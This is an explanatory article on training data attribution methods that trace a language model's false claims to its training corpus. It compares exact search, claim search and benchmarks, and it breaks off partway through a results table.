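# Telling reproduced from newly fabricated model outputs with training data attribution

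## What it means for a model output to be reproduced or fabricated

Training data attribution methods link a language model's output to the training documents that support it or caused it. Researchers use these methods to find mislabelled data, to credit authors and, increasingly, to find out where a false statement came from. A model may repeat an error from its training text or produce one that appears nowhere in that text, and the two kinds of error look the same to a reader. The possible remedies depend a good deal on which kind it is.

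### How developers train a language model

A language model assigns probabilities to the possible next *tokens* of a text, which are whole words or fragments of words. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), the model reads "So long and thanks for" and assigns "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" a probability of 0.33. To generate text, software draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text. Question answering works the same way. After a prompt that asks who wrote *The Origin of Species*, the most likely token is "Charles", and after "Charles" it is "Darwin".

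The probabilities depend on the model's *parameters*, billions of numbers that start out random. In *pretraining*, developers run the model over a huge body of text, the corpus, and at each position compare its prediction with the token that actually comes next. The *loss* measures how bad the prediction was. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct token, so a probability of 0.44 gives a loss of 0.82 (in natural logarithms) and 0.88 would give 0.13. Gradient descent then calculates which direction of change in each parameter would lower the loss, and moves the parameter a small step that way. This procedure doesn't distinguish true sentences from false ones, so the model gets a low loss on a conspiracy website by predicting the website's claims.

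*Post-training* turns the resulting text predictor into something that answers questions. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual steps for models with 7 and 32 billion parameters: further training on sample prompts with good responses, then on pairs of better and worse responses, then reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that pass a check. Post-training uses far less text than pretraining. For the smaller Olmo 3 model, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) counts 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining data (23.7 terabytes) and 45 billion tokens of post-training data (180 gigabytes), a ratio of about 130 to 1. A false claim can enter at any stage of training, so "training document" here means a document from any stage. Olmo 3's developers released all the data, while most leading developers keep theirs secret.

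The finished model does not contain its training corpus or an index linking its answers to source documents. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin et al., 2025) measured how much a model can store by training small models on strings of random bits. These strings have no pattern to learn, so any success at predicting them must come from storage. The measured capacity was about 3.6 bits per parameter. The paper also cites a recent model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. If the 3.6-bit figure carries over to a model of that size, which is much larger than the ones trained on random strings, its total capacity is about 0.002 bits per training token. Singling out one token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes 17 bits. Storage is uneven, and large models can reproduce some training passages word for word, but most of the corpus cannot be stored in any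 form that resembles a document.

Text in an answer can also come from the prompt, since many chatbots search the web and place the pages they find there. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) separates the prompt from training data because only training data changes the model's parameters. A claim copied from a retrieved page calls for ordinary citation checking, and training data attribution does not help.

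### One claim, four histories

A paragraph of output can mix statements of different origin, so the unit to judge is the *claim*, a single checkable statement. *HALOGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) also splits each output into its smallest checkable statements, then sorts the false ones into Types A, B and C by what the pretraining text contained.

Suppose a model is asked about a doctor and produces the sentence "Dr Lena Marr's hospital suspended her in 2019 for falsifying trial data." Marr is fictional, and in this example no hospital ever suspended her. The model could have come to produce this sentence in any of four ways.

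In the *copied* history, a blog post in the corpus contains this exact sentence. The output is then a *verbatim reproduction*, meaning it repeats a passage of the training text word for word.

In the *reworded* history, a news article in the corpus reports that the hospital barred Marr from work in 2019 after she made up results in a clinical trial. The output is a *paraphrased reproduction*, which states in other words a claim that a training document already makes. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) defines a valid paraphrase as a rewrite that is true in the same circumstances as its source. It also describes a looser test, entailment, which requires only that the claim follow from the document. An article reporting that in 2019 the hospital suspended all four doctors on a trial for falsifying its data, and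 listing Marr among them, would entail the claim without paraphrasing it.

In the *merged* history, the corpus holds two accurate records. One describes Lena Marr, who ran a clinical trial. The other describes a different Dr Marr, whose hospital did suspend her in 2019 for falsifying trial data. The output is a *recombination*: its parts occur in the training text, but no document makes the claim. Language models do merge people who share a name. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, collected 500 names from Wikipedia that several people share (4.6 on average) and had models write a biography for each name from five retrieved passages. For Dick Hanley, one model gave a swimmer's birth year and an American football figure's death year as one man's. A standard factuality score, which checks each fact separately against Wikipedia, rated that biography at 100 percent.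 When human annotators required that all the facts a reader would attach to one person be true of one person, scores for two open models fell by 8 to 16 percent. The models date from 2023, and because they had the passages in their prompts, the experiment gives no rate for mergers that happen inside the parameters.

In the *invented* history, no document links Marr to misconduct. Her name appears on a staff page and in a few author lists. The corpus does contain many stories about doctors who lost their jobs over falsified data, and the output follows that pattern with her name inserted.

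Part of the reason a model produces such a sentence, when it could decline to answer, is statistical. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) studies "arbitrary facts", such as birthdays, which no pattern helps to predict. The paper defines the singleton rate, roughly the share of such questions whose answer occurs exactly once in the training data, and uses it to prove lower bounds on a model's errors. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong because so many pages repeat it, whereas few pages repeat the facts about a doctor with a staff page and three publications. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) adds an account of what a model outputs when it lacks the fact. It divides the number of times a subject occurs with a particular continuation by the number of times it occurs with any continuation, and treats the result as a prior, the model's leaning before it takes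 account of the prompt. When two candidates compete, the model can produce the pairing with the higher frequency even though the prompt favours the other. In Marr's case, if 60 of every 100 training passages that give a reason for a doctor's suspension mentioned falsified data, the model would lean strongly towards that reason, whoever the doctor was.

### Truth is a separate matter

Whether an output is reproduced or new does not determine whether it is true. In the copied and reworded histories, the model faithfully repeats a false claim from a training document, so the output is a *reproduced falsehood*. In the merged and invented histories, the sentence is a *fabricated claim*, meaning a false claim that no training document states.

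The word "false" in that definition matters because models also produce new claims that are true. Morris and colleagues point out that a model can add two numbers correctly even if the equation was not in its training data. Combining facts from different documents can also produce a true claim. If one page lists Marr as working at a certain hospital in 2019 and another places that hospital in Leeds, the output "Lena Marr worked in Leeds in 2019" may be correct even if no document states it.

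Attribution cannot determine whether a claim is true. Someone has to compare the claim with a reference source, and people may disagree about which source to use. Ravichander and colleagues acknowledge this and name a single source of truth for each task in their benchmark. They also note that one corpus can contain conflicting claims, such as news articles that give Barack Obama's birthplace as Hawaii and conspiracy sites that give it as Kenya. A claim with a supporting document may therefore be false, and a model may have reproduced an error from the corpus even if the correct fact is also there.

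### Support, cause and storage

Much confusion about attribution comes from running together three questions that have different answers.

*Does a document support the claim?* A document supports a claim when it states or entails it. This relation is between two texts and does not depend on the model. As Worledge and colleagues remark, if a different model produced the same sentence, the same documents would support it. The methods for finding supporting documents are text search, which looks for matching words, and claim search, which looks for matching meaning.

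A training document's *causal influence* on an output is the change in the output that would follow from removing the document or giving it a different weight. Worledge and colleagues define it by comparing the model with a second one trained on the same corpus without the document. They distinguish scoring this comparison by the change in loss on the original answer, as existing methods do, from scoring it by whether the second model's answer still makes the same claim. If the original answer to a question about the Moon's diameter is 3,475 kilometres and the second model answers "3,475,000 meters", the document made no difference to the claim, however much the loss changed. If the second model answers "At least 3,000 kilometers", the document did make a difference. Training a second model for each suspected document is infeasible at full scale. Influence functions estimate the effect by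 calculus, without retraining, while datamodels learn to predict it from many retrained models, usually small ones.

Memorization tests probe a model to find out whether its parameters store a text. Getting the model to emit the text does not prove that it is stored. Morris and colleagues note that a suitable prompt can force a model to output almost any string, and that a correct output may come from general skill. They count a text as memorized only to the extent that the model makes it shorter to encode than a good general model of the language would.

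The answers come apart in practice. If five hundred websites carry the same false sentence about Marr, every one of them supports the claim, yet removing any single one would probably change nothing. A long feature about another disgraced doctor may have pushed the model towards the output although Marr's name occurs nowhere in it. In the simplest version of each history, the answers would look like this:

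| History | Document that supports the claim | Documents that caused the output | Text stored in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied | The blog post | The blog post, unless other pages repeat it | Probably the sentence itself |
| Reworded | The article | Mainly the article | Perhaps no passage word for word |
| Merged | None for the whole claim | Both records | Perhaps fragments of each |
| Invented | None | Many stories about other doctors, each contributing a little | Nothing about misconduct by Marr |

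*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) compares several families of methods and warns that using only one may give an investigator an incomplete view. It also warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method yields the answer they prefer.

### Where paraphrase shades into recombination

Real cases are less clear-cut than the four histories. The Marr claim has three parts: the hospital suspended her, it did so in 2019, and the reason was falsified trial data. Suppose an accurate article did exist, and reported that the hospital suspended Marr in 2019 in a dispute over working hours. Two of the three parts would then have a source. No document would make the whole claim, so by the definitions the output would be a recombination and a fabricated claim. Yet most readers who compared the article with the output would call the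 output a botched paraphrase.

Small changes in the article's wording can affect whether it supports the claim. The article might say that the hospital suspended Marr "after concerns about her trial records", "after an inquiry into irregular trial data", or "after an inquiry found that she had altered trial data". The last version supports the claim. The first does not, strictly speaking, though some readers would accept it. It is hard to say at what point between them the output becomes a paraphrase. Worledge and colleagues accept that inference in ordinary language is only approximate. Under their general definition, a document counts as an attribution when its score reaches a cutoff, which somebody has to set.

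Some evidence suggests that the mixture of reproduction and fabrication exists inside models, and not only in how their outputs are judged. Pham (2026), in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, corrupted sentences from the training data and had models restore them. A model trained on little text restored the original, while one trained on much more text restored some of the original words and replaced others, producing a new sentence with recalled pieces in it. These were small diffusion models, which repair a whole passage at once. Ordinary chatbots write from left to right and may behave differently.

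Counting the attested parts does not remove the difficulty, because some parts matter more than others. If the unsupported part were the year, the output would be a reproduced accusation with a wrong date. In the working-hours version, the unsupported part is the reason, which is the whole accusation. It is better to give a verdict on each part, with its source. The framework of Worledge and colleagues allows this, since separate clauses of a sentence may have separate sources. But every part of Dick Hanley's biography had a source, so a part-by-part verdict must also record whether any one document joins the parts, and whether it does so for the right person.

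## Searching the training text for matching words

The most direct way to look for a training document behind a claim is to search the corpus for the claim's words. This requires access to the whole corpus, so outsiders can do it only for models whose developers publish their data. Reading through several trillion tokens for every question would be far too slow, so search tools sort the corpus once and then look phrases up in the sorted version.

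### Exact search over trillions of tokens

The usual structure for this is a *suffix array*. A suffix is the part of a text that runs from some position to the end. Suppose the whole corpus were the sentence "the hospital suspended the doctor", with its words numbered from 0 to 4. It has five suffixes, one starting at each word, and in alphabetical order they are:

| Row | Starting position | Suffix |
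|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | doctor |
| 2 | 1 | hospital suspended the doctor |
| 3 | 2 | suspended the doctor |
| 4 | 3 | the doctor |
| 5 | 0 | the hospital suspended the doctor |

The suffix array is the middle column: 4, 1, 2, 3, 0. The computer doesn't need to store the suffixes, because it can read each one from the original text using its starting position.

Sorting puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other. The two occurrences of "the" are in rows 4 and 5, so a program can count them by finding only the first and last rows of that block. To find each one, it looks at the middle row of the list, works out whether the phrase belongs before or after it, discards the other half and repeats. Doubling the size of the corpus adds one step to each search, and a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens takes about 40 steps.

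A lookup is useful even when the phrase does not occur in the text. "The hospital barred the doctor" would fall between rows 4 and 5. Because the list is sorted, one of these two neighbours must be the suffix that matches the most words from the start of the phrase. Row 4 matches only "the" and row 5 matches "the hospital", so one lookup shows that the longest match starting at the first word is two words long.

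In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) built suffix arrays for several open corpora, the largest of which has 3 trillion tokens. Their index takes 7 bytes per token, two for the token and five for its entry in the array. The index stays on disk during a search, so a server without graphics processors can run it. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a compressed relative of the suffix array that takes 44% as much space as the original text but retrieves documents more slowly.

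### From an answer to its documents

Infini-gram searches for one phrase at a time, and someone checking a long answer does not know which phrases to look up. OLMoTrace, a system from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which also develops the Olmo models, chooses the phrases automatically. It searches everything OLMo 2 32B Instruct was trained on, which is 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens from pretraining, post-training and a short stage between them (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025). It works in five steps.

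OLMoTrace first looks up, for every token in the answer, the longest stretch starting there that occurs somewhere in the corpus, using the comparison with two neighbours described above. It then drops any stretch that lies inside a longer one. A match may not begin or end in the middle of a word, or continue past a full stop or a line break, so no match found in this step is longer than a sentence.

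The second step removes the less distinctive stretches. For each stretch, the program multiplies together the frequencies of its tokens in the training data. The product is small when the stretch is long or contains rare words. The program keeps the stretches with the smallest products, one for every 20 tokens of the answer, or 23 for an answer of average length (458 tokens). The developers first tried keeping the longest stretches, but this retrieved less relevant documents.

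Next the program fetches up to ten documents for each remaining stretch, choosing ten at random if there are more. It then merges overlapping stretches into one highlight and combines snippets from the same document.

Finally it ranks the documents with BM25, a standard formula that scores a document by the words it shares with a query and gives rare words more weight. The query is the user's prompt plus the whole answer. The reader sees the answer beside a panel of documents, with its matches highlighted more brightly where the documents are more relevant. When OpenAI's GPT-4o rated the results for 98 conversations on a scale from 0 to 3, the top-ranked documents scored 1.82 on average, and 63 percent of them scored at least 2. These ratings measure only whether a document is on the right topic, so a document can score high without supporting any claim in the answer.

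*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) illustrates the method with a model's short biography of the singer Celine Dion. One match is "Her career took off when she won the 1988" and another is "Eurovision Song Contest with the song 'Ne". The claim that Dion won the contest in 1988 spans both matches, so neither contains all of it. Someone would have to read the documents to find out whether any of them makes the claim.

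Ai2 has extended OLMoTrace to newer models, including Olmo 3, according to an Ai2 announcement quoted in Simon Willison's weblog review of that model. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, rebuilt the system from its published description because Ai2 had released only the interface to the index. Their version, SimpleTrace, handles large batches of outputs and lets a match continue past the end of a sentence. OLMoTrace merges all overlapping matches, so a merged passage may not occur anywhere in the corpus, which matters when highlights are used as evidence. SimpleTrace merges two matches only if the combined passage also occurs in the corpus. In a test on 360 passages from three corpora, SimpleTrace found the exact text every time and the original document in 357 cases. The other three passages each appeared in more than ten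 documents, and SimpleTrace had retrieved other copies.

### What a match shows

Liu, Blanton and colleagues write that OLMoTrace users should not assume the retrieved documents caused the output, or treat them as supporting evidence or citations for it. They defend the approach by arguing that documents with overlapping wording are likely to have been influential, but call this a heuristic. Ai2's press release made bolder claims, presenting OLMoTrace as a way to understand hallucinations and check facts, and as a source of the data traces that auditing and regulation require. An auditor would do better to rely on the paper's more cautious account.

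In the paper's first case study, a model wrote that the Space Needle in Seattle "was built for the 1962 World Fair". OLMoTrace found the same words in the training data, and the user could open a document, see which website it came from and judge whether to trust it. The tool saves the user a search, but the user still has to judge the claim from the page and the words around the match. For example, a blog post that began "It is not true that Dr Lena Marr's hospital suspended her in 2019 for falsifying trial data" would contain every word of the Marr claim in order while denying it.

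In the second case study, a model wrote a story in the style of Tolkien that included the line "I'm going on an adventure". OLMoTrace matched the line to a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. The match shows that the model didn't invent the phrase, but not that it got the phrase from that story, because the line is well known from the 2012 film of *The Hobbit* and many pages may quote it. In a third example, a step in a combinatorics solution that calculates the 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10 appeared word for word in the post-training data. Here too, a model that can do the arithmetic could write the same line without having seen it.

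### Matches by chance

In a corpus of several trillion tokens, many ordinary phrases will match whether or not the model copied anything. To measure how long such matches tend to be, Barmina and colleagues collected sentences that do not occur whole in the training data and searched for their parts. The longest match in a sentence averaged 6.5 to 8 tokens, depending on the corpus, which is more than half the average sentence length of 11 to 15 tokens. The longest match overall was 49 tokens. Liu, Min and colleagues had found something similar in human-written documents that were not in the indexed text. At the median position in such a document, the six preceding tokens already occurred together somewhere in the 360 billion indexed tokens.

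OLMoTrace's second step filters out some of these matches, but it keeps fixed expressions that contain rare words. For the name of a government agency or a drug, the product of its token frequencies can be very small even if the name appears on thousands of pages.

Earlier researchers instead measured how much of a model's text is new. They used *n-gram novelty*, the share of all runs of n words (or n tokens) in a text that occur nowhere in the training data. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) used a set of tests called RAVEN to compare text from small models with human text held out of training. In the models' text, 2 to 3 percent of two-word runs and 17 to 22 percent of three-word runs were new, compared with 6 percent and 31 percent in the human text. For runs longer than six words, the models' text was more novel than the human text.

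*Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (2024) used an index that can check runs of any length and found nearly the reverse. It studied the larger Pythia models, which were trained on the Pile, an open corpus of about 300 billion tokens. Their runs of more than four tokens were less novel than those in human documents written after the Pile's cutoff date. The size of the models and their training data may explain the difference, but the choice of human text matters at least as much. The same model output looked more novel than the human text in the Pile's own validation set, 25 percent of which shared a run of 50 tokens with the training data.

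The *Creativity Index*, introduced in *AI as Humanity's Salieri* (2024), combines many match lengths into one score. For a given length L, it takes the share of a text's words that lie outside every matching run of L or more words, and it adds up these shares over a range of lengths. In a 20-word text whose only match is seven words long, 13 words lie outside the match, so the share is 0.65 for lengths 5, 6 and 7 and 1 for anything longer. This text gets 65 percent of the highest possible score over lengths 5 to 7 but 85 percent over lengths 5 to 11, so a wider range can hide copying. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025) reports that the difference between plots by human writers and text by models became negligible when the range went from 5–7 to 5–11. The index is still in use, and *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) includes it among the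 five measures it compares.

Newer studies check each output against the model's complete corpus and count only long matches. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, show why length matters. They gave OLMo 2 32B the first 50 tokens of Wikipedia passages and checked whether it continued them exactly. It produced the next 10 tokens for 7.54 percent of passages from its training data. For passages from entries dated after training had ended, the corresponding rate was 1.84 percent, about a quarter as high, and there the model had nothing to copy. With 50 tokens the rates were 0.74 and 0.04 percent, and the second figure came from a single passage that turned out to have been in the training data after all. (Other researchers have reported models completing text after its source was removed, a matter for the tests of memorization.)

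Barmina and colleagues count only matches of at least 50 tokens. When they prompted their models with everyday sentences, fewer than 1 percent of the continuations contained such a match. With sentences chosen to resemble the training data, the figure was 1.4 to 2.8 percent. For Olmo 3 32B with no prompt, it was 41 percent, but most of the long matches were coding exercises and other code. These were base models, so chatbots, which have had post-training, may behave differently. Still, a single false claim is usually much shorter than 50 tokens, so a search for the claim alone will seldom return a match long enough to rule out chance.

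### Confidence as a sign of copying

It would be convenient if a model's own probabilities gave copying away. A model that is almost certain of every next word might well be reciting. Wuhrmann, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them*, tested this idea on a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. They took short quotations from Wikipedia articles on genetics, nuclear physics, drugs and cryptography and had the model continue them, 800 times in all. They then looked for stretches in which the model had given every token a probability of at least 0.9, cut these into overlapping windows of six tokens, and searched for each window in the Pile. (Perplexity, for a single token, is one divided by its probability, so low perplexity means high confidence.)

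Of 4,701 confident windows, 1,909 (41 percent) occurred in the Pile. The matched share ranged from 25 percent for nuclear physics to 67 percent for drugs, where long drug names recur and the Pile contains a large biomedical literature. About a fifth of all windows had fewer than 50 matches, few enough for a person to read through.

Much of the model's confidence had a simpler cause. In 21 percent of the windows, it was repeating part of its prompt. Elsewhere it had fallen into a loop or was completing a technical phrase largely determined by grammar and subject. One window with no match read "the exchanged keys are computationally indistinguishable from", which is ordinary wording in cryptography. The researchers also varied the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token. On the genetics prompts, lowering it from 0.7 to 0.2 raised the number of confident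 windows from 1,337 to 8,787, but the share of them with a match stayed between 31 and 36 percent.

The 59 percent is probably too high, because the index and the model divided text into tokens differently and the search may have missed some windows that do occur in the Pile. The 41 percent is too high as an estimate of copying, because the prompts came from documents in the Pile and because a six-token match is no longer than the matches Barmina and colleagues found in unseen sentences. The study also searched only for windows the model was confident in, so it can't show whether such windows match more often than ones the model was unsure of. The results still show that a model can be confident in text it did not copy.

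### One changed word

The opposite error occurs because changing one word breaks an exact match. Suppose that the blog post from the copied history contains the Marr sentence, and that the model writes "barred" in place of "suspended". The twelve-word match breaks into "Dr Lena Marr's hospital" and "her in 2019 for falsifying trial data", pieces of four and seven words. If the model keeps "suspended" but changes 2019 to 2018, the pieces are seven and four words long. The first change hardly affects the claim and the second makes it a different claim, but the search results look much the same, with pieces about as long as those that match by chance.

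In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026) cut fragments from 100,000 programs, replaced some of the recurring names in them with random strings, and used OLMoTrace to search for the source of each fragment. A search scored 100 if the true source came first, 50 if it came second, and so on. OLMoTrace averaged 39.2 on fragments of 30 tokens and 44.3 on fragments of 60. Their own hybrid method scored 68.9 and 89.6. It first retrieves 100 candidates with a neural network and then compares *fingerprints*, hashes of very short character sequences, most of which stay the same when a name changes. These scores may somewhat overstate the hybrid's advantage, since they seem to come from a mixture of altered and unaltered fragments. On fragments of only seven tokens, OLMoTrace scored 26.1 and the hybrid 10.5, probably because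 such short fragments seldom include a changed name.

Several tools are meant to allow for small changes. *AI as Humanity's Salieri* pairs its index with DJ Search, which slides a start marker and an end marker along a text and checks the words between them against a reference corpus. It needs at most two checks per word, and it can accept stretches with similar meaning as well as identical ones. *CreativityPrism* (2025) reuses the index but leaves out matching by meaning, because it took a lot of computation and the results depended heavily on how similar two stretches had to be to count as a match.

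*SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) brings inexact matching to trillions of tokens. It represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for words with similar uses. For the query "olympics gold medal", it lists the words close to "olympics" and drops those that the corpus does not contain. It extends each remaining word with words close to "gold", drops the pairs that never occur, and repeats the process for the third word. Dropping candidates at each step keeps their number manageable. The search can also skip or insert a word, with a small penalty for words like "the" and a larger one for more informative words.

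A search that also accepts similar words can find many more matches than an exact search. In a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, "olympics gold medalist" occurs 838 times and "olympic gold medalist" 95,816 times, and an exact search for the first phrase finds none of the second. But the similar-word search ranks "olympics silver medalist" above the British spelling "olympic gold medallist", so it can penalize a difference in spelling more than a difference that changes the claim.

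Yoneda and colleagues used SoftMatcha 2 to look for test questions that had leaked into training text. Exact search flagged 338 of 2,564 questions. SoftMatcha 2 flagged 36 more, and the researchers confirmed 29 of these by reading them. Of the 29, 18 were the same question with trivial changes, and 11 used the same template with different numbers, such as a puzzle about two numbers with another sum and difference. In an audit of a factual claim, a match with different numbers would be the wrong document. The tool also compares text word by word, so it does not connect "U.S." with "United States" and cannot find a fully reworded sentence, which requires a search by meaning.

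### Cost

All these systems put most of the expense into the index, which a developer or institute builds once for each corpus.

| System | Corpus | Preparing the corpus once | Tracing one output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infini-gram (Liu, Min and colleagues) | 1.4 trillion tokens | About 48 hours on one machine with 128 processors; 10 terabytes | Under 0.02 seconds to count one phrase |
| OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues) | 4.6 trillion tokens | Index on 40 terabytes of disks | 4.46 seconds for an answer of 458 tokens, before merging and ranking |
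| SimpleTrace (Barmina and colleagues) | About 6 trillion tokens | 60,000 to 70,000 processor-hours; 52 terabytes | 7.4 seconds for a batch of 64 passages |
| SoftMatcha 2 (Yoneda and colleagues) | 1.4 trillion tokens | 53.8 hours; 21.6 terabytes, including the text | Under 0.3 seconds for 95 percent of short phrases |

The rebuilt OLMoTrace took 141 seconds on the same machine and the same 64 passages. Reading from disk is the bottleneck. Liu, Blanton and colleagues estimate that OLMoTrace needs about 960 separate disk reads for every token of an answer.

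For the Marr claim, exact search can identify the copied history, because the whole sentence, including the name, would match the blog post. It cannot tell the reworded, merged and invented histories apart, because all three would produce only short matching fragments, as any new sentence would. Near-verbatim search would also catch a copy with a word or two changed, but finding no match with either search is far from proof that no source exists.

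## Searching the training text for matching claims

In the reworded history, the article says that the hospital barred Lena Marr from work in 2019 after she made up trial results. This is the same claim as the model's sentence, but a phrase search would miss it because the wording differs. A search for the claim itself can rank documents by the words they share with the claim, rank them by closeness in meaning, or have a language model read candidate documents and decide whether each one supports the claim. Many systems use a fast ranking method to pick candidates and a slower model to check them.

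### Ranking by shared words

BM25, the formula OLMoTrace uses to order its results, ignores word order and adds up a weight for every word of the claim that occurs in a document. In a simplified version, the weight is the logarithm of the number of documents in the corpus divided by the number that contain the word. (The full formula also gives some credit for repeated words and marks down long documents.) Suppose a corpus of one million documents contains both the article about Lena Marr and the report on the other Dr Marr from the merged history. With invented word counts, the scores for the Marr claim might be:

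| Word in the claim | Documents containing it | Weight | Article on Lena Marr | Report on the other Dr Marr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marr | 10 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| Lena | 1,000 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 0 |
| falsifying | 1,000 | 6.9 | 0 | 6.9 |
| suspended | 20,000 | 3.9 | 0 | 3.9 |
| hospital | 50,000 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| trial | 50,000 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2019 | 100,000 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| data | 200,000 | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 |
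| Total | | | 26.7 | 32.2 |

BM25 finds the article because few documents contain the name Marr, but it ranks the report about the wrong doctor first because that report shares the claim's vocabulary. A reader could open all ten documents here, but if the doctor's name were Smith, the article might be thousands of places down the list.

In *FASTTRACK*, Chen, Kang and colleagues (2024) measured how much BM25's precision and recall fall when the wording changes. They searched for 100 factual statements in a pool of 10,000 sentences, knowing which sentences expressed each fact. They then reworded the statements with a paraphrasing model and searched again. Precision is the share of retrieved sentences that express the fact, and recall is the share of all sentences expressing the fact that the search retrieves.

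| Results examined | Precision, original | Precision, paraphrased | Recall, original | Recall, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Top 10 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Top 25 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.42 |

Recall is low in the first row because many sentences in the pool express the same fact and a single result can cover only one of them. BM25 still worked fairly well after paraphrasing, probably because paraphrasing tends to leave names unchanged.

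Searching by shared words can also return documents that contradict the claim. For the claim that a company's network reached more than 100 million unique visitors a month, BM25's first result supported it with a figure of 221 million. The second contradicted it with a figure of 95 million, and the third was about a franchise that had sold 26 million units.

### Ranking by meaning

Embedding search uses a neural network that turns a passage into one vector of several hundred numbers. The network is trained to give passages with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. The search software cuts the corpus into chunks and computes a vector for each one in advance. To trace a claim, it computes the claim's vector and returns the chunks with the highest *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

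In the reworded history, "barred from work" should affect the vector much as "suspended" does, and "made up results" much as "falsifying data" does, so the article could rank high even with few words in common. But one vector summarises the whole chunk, and a name, a date or the word "not" may hardly change it. Stories about other disgraced doctors could therefore be just as close to the claim, and so could an article that cleared Marr.

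Chen and colleagues give an example of this kind of error. They searched for the source of a statement about the Comptroller of Maryland, using vectors from inside a fine-tuned language model. The top three results were about the mayor of Moscow, an embassy in Nicosia and the town council of Edmonton. All three involve places and public bodies, but none mentions Maryland. Embedding networks built for search do better, but they also score text by resemblance.

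### Checking whether a document supports the claim

A language model that reads the claim and the document together can use details that a single vector loses. For the Marr claim, it should accept the article and reject the report on the other Dr Marr, provided the report contains enough to tell the two women apart.

Running such a model over a whole corpus for every claim is impractical, so FASTTRACK narrows the search first. It sorts the texts into clusters of similar content, splitting any cluster of more than 100 texts, and has GPT-4 write keywords for each cluster. For each claim, the system picks the clusters whose keywords resemble it. GPT-4 then reads their texts 15 at a time and marks each text 1 if it supports the claim and 0 if it does not. The system returns only the texts marked 1, so it returns nothing if there are none.

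On the 100 statements above, FASTTRACK reached an F1 score (an average of precision and recall that is low if either is low) of 0.72, compared with 0.40 for BM25. On a second set, built from Wikipedia revisions so that very similar passages support and refute the same claim, FASTTRACK scored 0.91 and BM25 scored 0.55.

GPT-4 failed to recognize that "President of the Executive Yuan" and "Premier of Taiwan" are the same office. It also wrongly accepted a report of 182 COVID-19 cases in Kerala on 28 March as support for the claim that there had been more than 20 by 14 March. Newer models would probably make fewer such errors, but a better judge cannot recover a document that the first stage missed. On the first set, even a perfect judge would have reached a recall of only 0.83.

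FASTTRACK's largest test pool held 100,000 texts, whereas a pretraining corpus holds billions of documents. *InfiniSearch* (Ruckdeschel, Bogers and Rogers, 2026) searches all of OLMo 2's training data by adding synonyms to exact search. A language model picks out the key terms of a claim and suggests alternatives, such as "compassion fatigue" for "vicarious trauma" (the distress of people who work with trauma victims). The system looks up rare terms singly and common terms in pairs. One small network then filters the results by embedding, and another ranks them by reading the claim and each document together. Since "Marr" is rare, this kind of search could collect every document that contains the name.

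In a case study, the researchers split part of an OLMo 2 answer about vicarious trauma into eleven claims. OLMoTrace had matched the answer's list of symptoms to documents about doctors' mental health and about perfectionism. When InfiniSearch ranked those documents together with the ones it had retrieved, the highest-ranked OLMoTrace document came 46th. InfiniSearch's own ranking network produced that order, which may favour its results, but its top documents were clearly closer to the subject.

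The retrieved passages did not always support the claim. For the claim that vicarious trauma can cause burnout, the top passage was about how satisfaction and resilience can reduce the effects of burnout. Most claims also had irrelevant documents in their top 20. An auditor would still need to check whether the retrieved passages entail the claim.

### A test with invented articles

To measure how often a search finds the true source of a model's answer, researchers need to know that source. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) therefore had three language models write Wikipedia-style articles about people, places and events that do not exist. They then removed near-duplicates and any article whose title might be real. The remaining 3,537 articles form a benchmark called FakeWiki, which has five questions per article, with answers of at most five words.

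The researchers also made variants of each article. A paraphrase keeps the facts and changes the wording. A "retro" document hides the five answers in an article on an unrelated topic, for example in a footnote or caption. An *anti-document* keeps the topic and most of the wording, but drops or alters the facts that answer the questions. The anti-document for the Marr article would be a profile of Marr that keeps the hospital and the trial but omits the suspension.

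Li and colleagues further trained nine open models, with 1.1 to 8 billion parameters, on the FakeWiki text but not on the questions. They then asked the models the questions in five ways and used each search method to rank likely source documents for each answer. Recall at 10 is the percentage of answers for which the first ten results include any valid version of the source article, not counting anti-documents.

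| How the question was asked | Best retrieval baseline | SteerFuse | ScoringModel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly | 55.7 | 69.2 | 77.2 |
| With many words swapped for unrelated ones | 39.1 | 30.5 | 44.4 |
| Inside a role-play | 42.9 | 50.1 | 62.5 |
| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7 | 47.0 | 59.2 |
| Indirectly | 12.0 | 14.5 | 17.7 |
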